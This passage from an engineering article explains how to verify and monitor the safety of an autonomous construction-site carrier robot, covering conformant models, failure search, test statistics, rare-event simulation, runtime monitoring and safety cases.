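A proof about the carrier's stopping distance is no use if its real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones. A brake's behaviour can also vary between tests. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) tested the same car brake disc and pads eight times at different temperatures, with the disc dry, wet or previously corroded. Models of individual tests predicted the brake pressure well, but a single model fitted to six of the tests had more than seven times the squared error of the worst individual model.

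One solution is a model that predicts a range instead of a single value. Software widens the bounds on the model's uncertain quantities just enough for the range to contain every measurement. If a reachability check finds the whole range safe, the real machine is safe too, as long as its behaviour stays within that range. In eight brake tests, the range calibrated on six also contained the measurements from the other two.

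If a new run comes from the same conditions as $n$ test runs, the average probability that it stays within the range is at least

$$1-\frac{k}{n+1},$$

where $k$ is the number of parameters the software had to fit. With 12 parameters, a probability of 95% takes 239 tests. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that eight tests are far too few for a useful guarantee, and all eight used the same brake command. The carrier's engineers would have to brake from different speeds, with and without a load, on clean, dusty and wet floors.

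Engineers can also measure parts such as the brakes and the scanner separately, then combine the measured ranges. Lützow and colleagues prove that the combined range still contains the behaviour of the whole machine, although it is usually wider than a range measured on the assembled machine.

### Searching for failures in simulation

Engineers can simulate a worker stepping in front of the carrier a million times without endangering anyone, but random runs may never produce a collision that requires an unusual combination of events. Failure search, or falsification, uses the robustness score to look for that combination. After each run, the program changes the situation in a way that should lower the score, and it stops when the score becomes negative. For the carrier, it could vary when a worker steps out, how fast the worker walks and how much dust is on the floor.

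*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. With full throttle at first and none later, the car peaks just below the limit and scores +0.42. With full throttle throughout, it scores −0.21, and a negative score means it broke the limit. Random search found no violation in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. The best specialised tool needed 4.8 simulations on average to find one. A small, older language model needed only one simulation, because it could work out what to try from the names "throttle" and "brake".

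The language model matched or beat the best existing tool on 14 of 21 requirements, but it found no violation of four others within its limit of 100 simulations. A specialised tool found violations of all four in every attempt. Two of the four concern the car's gears, which change in whole steps, so the score often stays the same and cannot guide the search.

A failure search may find nothing because the search is weak. Engineers can test this by planting a fault, such as making the simulated brakes weaker than the filter assumes, and checking whether the search finds it. Failure search also doesn't show how often a failure will happen. A collision it finds might occur once a week or never in the life of the building.

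### From a dummy to a shared corridor

Simulators leave out some site conditions, such as plaster dust on the scanner window or a slight slope in the floor. People may also react differently to a simulated robot because it can't hurt them. Engineers can measure part of the difference between simulation and reality by repeating the simulated runs on site. If the simulated carrier stops in 1.425 m and the real one needs 1.6 m, any simulated run that ended with less than 17.5 cm to spare could be a collision on site.

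Liu and Tomizuka designed their two test set-ups, the simulated arm and the real arm with movable boxes, to keep people physically apart from the robot during early trials. The simulated arm can't hurt anyone, and engineers can use the recordings to improve their models of people. However, the simulator may miss details of how the real robot moves. The real arm tests the actual motors, sensors and delays, with an extra emergency check in case of contact, but a box can't move in as many ways as a person.

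The carrier's trials could follow the same principle:

1. **Dummy:** A cable pulls a dummy out of a doorway at 1.6 m/s and faster. The team repeats this with the dummy standing, crouching and holding a board that hides its legs.
2. **Separated operator:** A person walks towards the carrier behind a steel rail that would stop the carrier but doesn't block the scanner's view.
3. **Shared space:** The carrier starts at 0.2 m/s, a speed at which it stops within 6 cm, while a supervisor holds an emergency stop. The team then raises the speed in steps.

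The team should move to the next stage only when it can explain every unexpected stop and every gap that was smaller than predicted. If it changes the brakes or the detection software, it should go back to testing with the dummy.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a robot fails in a share $p$ of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence:

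$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 runs without a failure, a robot's failure rate could still be about 1%. A carrier that makes 50 deliveries a day completes 300 in six days, and at a 1% failure rate it would fail about once every two days. Kim notes that robot demonstrations typically rest on 10 to 100 trials. If none of those trials fail, the failure rate could still be as high as 26% after 10 trials, or 3% after 100.

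For failures per hour, the formula becomes $t=3/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the failure rate to rule out and $t$ is the number of failure-free hours needed. Performance level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours, so showing this by testing alone would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. That is 342 years for one carrier running nonstop, or 3.4 years for a hundred. If one dangerous failure occurs during the test, the total rises to 4.7 million hours.

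Self-driving cars face the same problem. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) discusses a RAND study which found that such cars would have to drive about 5 billion miles to show that they cause 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. At that lower rate, about 43 people would die during the test.

These figures assume independent runs, but real runs often share a cause of failure. Suppose the 300 deliveries took place on ten days, and the carrier fails only on dusty days. The record then contains ten independent observations, so up to 26% of days could still be dangerous. The drone's flights have a similar weakness, because each map supplied 12 of the starting points. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines how confident an assessor can be when successive runs may not be independent. It finds that consecutive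 failures require even more testing than the same number of failures spread out.

Only relevant hours should count. A carrier that drives all night through an empty building gathers no evidence that it detects people.

### Updates, new sites and earlier evidence

A software update can introduce a new fault, so failure-free hours from before the update no longer bound the failure rate after it. If a hundred carriers run nonstop and receive an update every month, each version runs for about 73,000 hours in total. If there are no failures in that time, engineers can rule out only rates above 41 per million hours, which is 41 times the limit for level d. They can keep some of the earlier evidence if they can show that the update doesn't affect the part they tested. A change to the delivery schedule, for example, shouldn't affect a separate emergency-stop circuit.

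Moving to another site has a similar effect, because the floor, the lighting and the crew change. The same site can also change, such as when another contractor cuts a new doorway. Lützow and colleagues say that no statistical guarantee is possible after a design change until engineers have enough new measurements. In the meantime, engineers can use their judgement to widen the model's range and check whether the wider range is still safe.

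Good evidence from elsewhere can shorten the test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a Bayesian method that combines test results with the assessor's earlier confidence and may reduce testing to a feasible amount. For example, an assessor might be 90% sure that the carrier has one dangerous failure per million hours, and think that otherwise it has ten. About 83,000 hours without a dangerous failure would raise that confidence to 95%, and a hundred carriers could complete them in five weeks. But if the assessor thinks the alternative is two failures per million hours, the same increase takes about 747,000 hours, or ten months with a hundred carriers. Because the amount of testing depends heavily on the assessor's initial opinion, the assessor has to justify that opinion with evidence such as the record of similar machines.

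### Simulating rare events

Rare-event simulation makes dangerous conditions common and then corrects for how rare they really are. Suppose the floor is dusty on one delivery in 100, and a worker steps out close ahead on one in 1,000. If the two are unrelated, they coincide once in 100,000 deliveries. An engineer can make both happen in each of 100 simulated runs. If 20 of those end in a collision, the estimated rate is

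$$0.2\times\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{1000}=2\text{ per million deliveries},$$

or one collision in about 27 years at 50 deliveries a day.

But the two conditions may share a cause. If workers cut boards beside the doorway, they create dust and also keep stepping into the corridor. In the worst case, the floor is dusty every time somebody steps out, and the collision rate becomes 200 per million deliveries, or one collision every 100 days. This change comes only from the assumption about how often the conditions coincide, because the simulated collisions are the same.

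The method also leaves out any cause of collision that isn't in the simulator. If a real scanner can miss a dark jacket but the simulated one never does, making other dangers more common won't reveal that failure. Rare-event simulation is better for comparing two designs against known dangers than for supporting a claim of one failure per million hours.

### Monitoring after the robot starts work

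Monitoring should first check the assumptions behind the proof. The carrier's proof assumes braking of 1 m/s², a reaction time of 0.2 s and people walking no faster than 1.6 m/s. The carrier can log all of these, but ordinary stops rarely use full braking, so weak brakes may go unnoticed until an emergency. A short full-braking test on an empty stretch of corridor each morning would reveal weak brakes.

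A robot that relies on a neural network also has to detect when its input differs from the training data. Thumm and colleagues added this check to their camera system. When the check flags an input as unfamiliar, the software uses its last accepted forecast of the person's movement, so the arm doesn't have to stop for every bad image. This reduced interruptions by 24% in trials on a real arm. The stored forecast covers only 0.4 s, so it can't replace the cameras for long.

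Engineers can prove that a monitor follows its rules. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents a monitor written in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about the program. The proofs show that the monitor never lets the robot continue when its rules forbid it, and that it intervenes no more than necessary. But the proofs don't cover the sensors. If the scanner misses somebody standing in the corridor, the monitor will follow its rules and let the carrier drive on.

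The log should record every filter intervention, with the proposed command, the executed command and the distance to the nearest person. It should also record near misses, which need a numerical definition, such as any moment when a person is closer than the protective separation distance for the carrier's speed. Interventions and near misses are much more common than injuries, so they reveal a change sooner. If the filter usually intervenes about ten times a week, a week with 25 interventions is very unlikely to be chance.

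A drop in interventions isn't always a good sign, because the crew may have learned to keep clear or the scanner may have stopped detecting some workers. Workers' own reports are a useful check because they don't depend on the scanner.

The site also needs rules for withdrawing the carrier, and it should agree them before anyone is under pressure to finish a delivery. For example:

- If the carrier touches a person or fails its morning stop test, take it out of service at once.
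- If full braking falls below 1 m/s², reduce the top speed. At 0.5 m/s², a top speed of 0.89 m/s keeps the protective separation distance at 4.4 m.
- If braking falls below 0.5 m/s², stop using the carrier until somebody has found and fixed the cause.
- If weekly interventions double or halve without an obvious reason, investigate before the next shift.

The person who applies these rules should not be responsible for delivery targets. Before the carrier returns to service, the team should find and fix the cause of the failure, then repeat the test that the carrier failed. A week without incidents isn't enough, since even 300 deliveries without a failure don't rule out a failure rate of 1%.

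### A safety case for the carrier

A safety case is a written argument that a machine is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. The carrier's main claim might be: "In this level corridor, the carrier will be stationary before anyone walking at up to 1.6 m/s reaches it, and it will not block the way out in a fire." A short version of the argument could look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What it depends on |
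|---|---|---|
| Every permitted speed leaves room to stop | Reachability proof | Braking of at least 1 m/s² and a reaction within 0.2 s |
| The real carrier stops as modelled | 300 loaded stops, none longer than predicted | A swept floor |
| The scanner detects people and triggers the stop | Level d certificate and trials with dummies | A clean scanner window and a clear view |
| The corridor matches the map | An inspection each morning | Other contractors reporting new doorways and closed stairs |
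| The carrier clears the corridor in a fire | Evacuation drills | A working alarm link and empty bays |

The argument holds only if every supporting claim is true. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25%.

The evidence is weakest for braking. The proof is exact and the certificate covers failures down to one in a million hours, but 300 good stops are still consistent with one long stop in 100. Those results also don't cover an unswept floor, and people have to remember to sweep it. A long stop hurts somebody only if a person is in the way, so the injury rate should be well below 1%, but none of this evidence shows how far below.

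It would be better to assume braking of 0.5 m/s² all the time and limit the carrier to 0.89 m/s than to run another 300 tests on a clean floor, which would not help much. A 60 m trip would then take 67 s instead of 40 s, but the carrier would still stop in time on a floor dusty enough to halve its braking.

### Common overclaims

The following questions can help a buyer, an inspector or a site manager judge a claim about a robot's safety.

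| Claim | Question that exposes the gap |
|---|---|
| "We have proved that the robot is safe." | Which model does the proof cover, and who measured whether the machine matches it? |
| "A barrier function guarantees safety." | Can the real brakes carry out a safe command in every state the guarantee covers? |
| "The network passed in 99.9% of states." | Where are the others, and how often does the robot go there? |
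| "Our search found no violations." | Did it find a fault that somebody had planted? |
| "It completed 1,000 runs without a failure." | How many of those runs were independent, and is a failure rate of 0.3% acceptable? |
| "The fleet has a million hours without an injury." | How many of those hours were near people and with the current software? |
| "Simulation predicts one collision in 27 years." | Which causes of collision does the simulator include, and which does it treat as unrelated? |
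| "The robot meets performance level d." | Does that cover the whole path from detecting a person to stopping? |
| "Interventions have fallen by half." | Is the corridor safer, or is the scanner missing people? |
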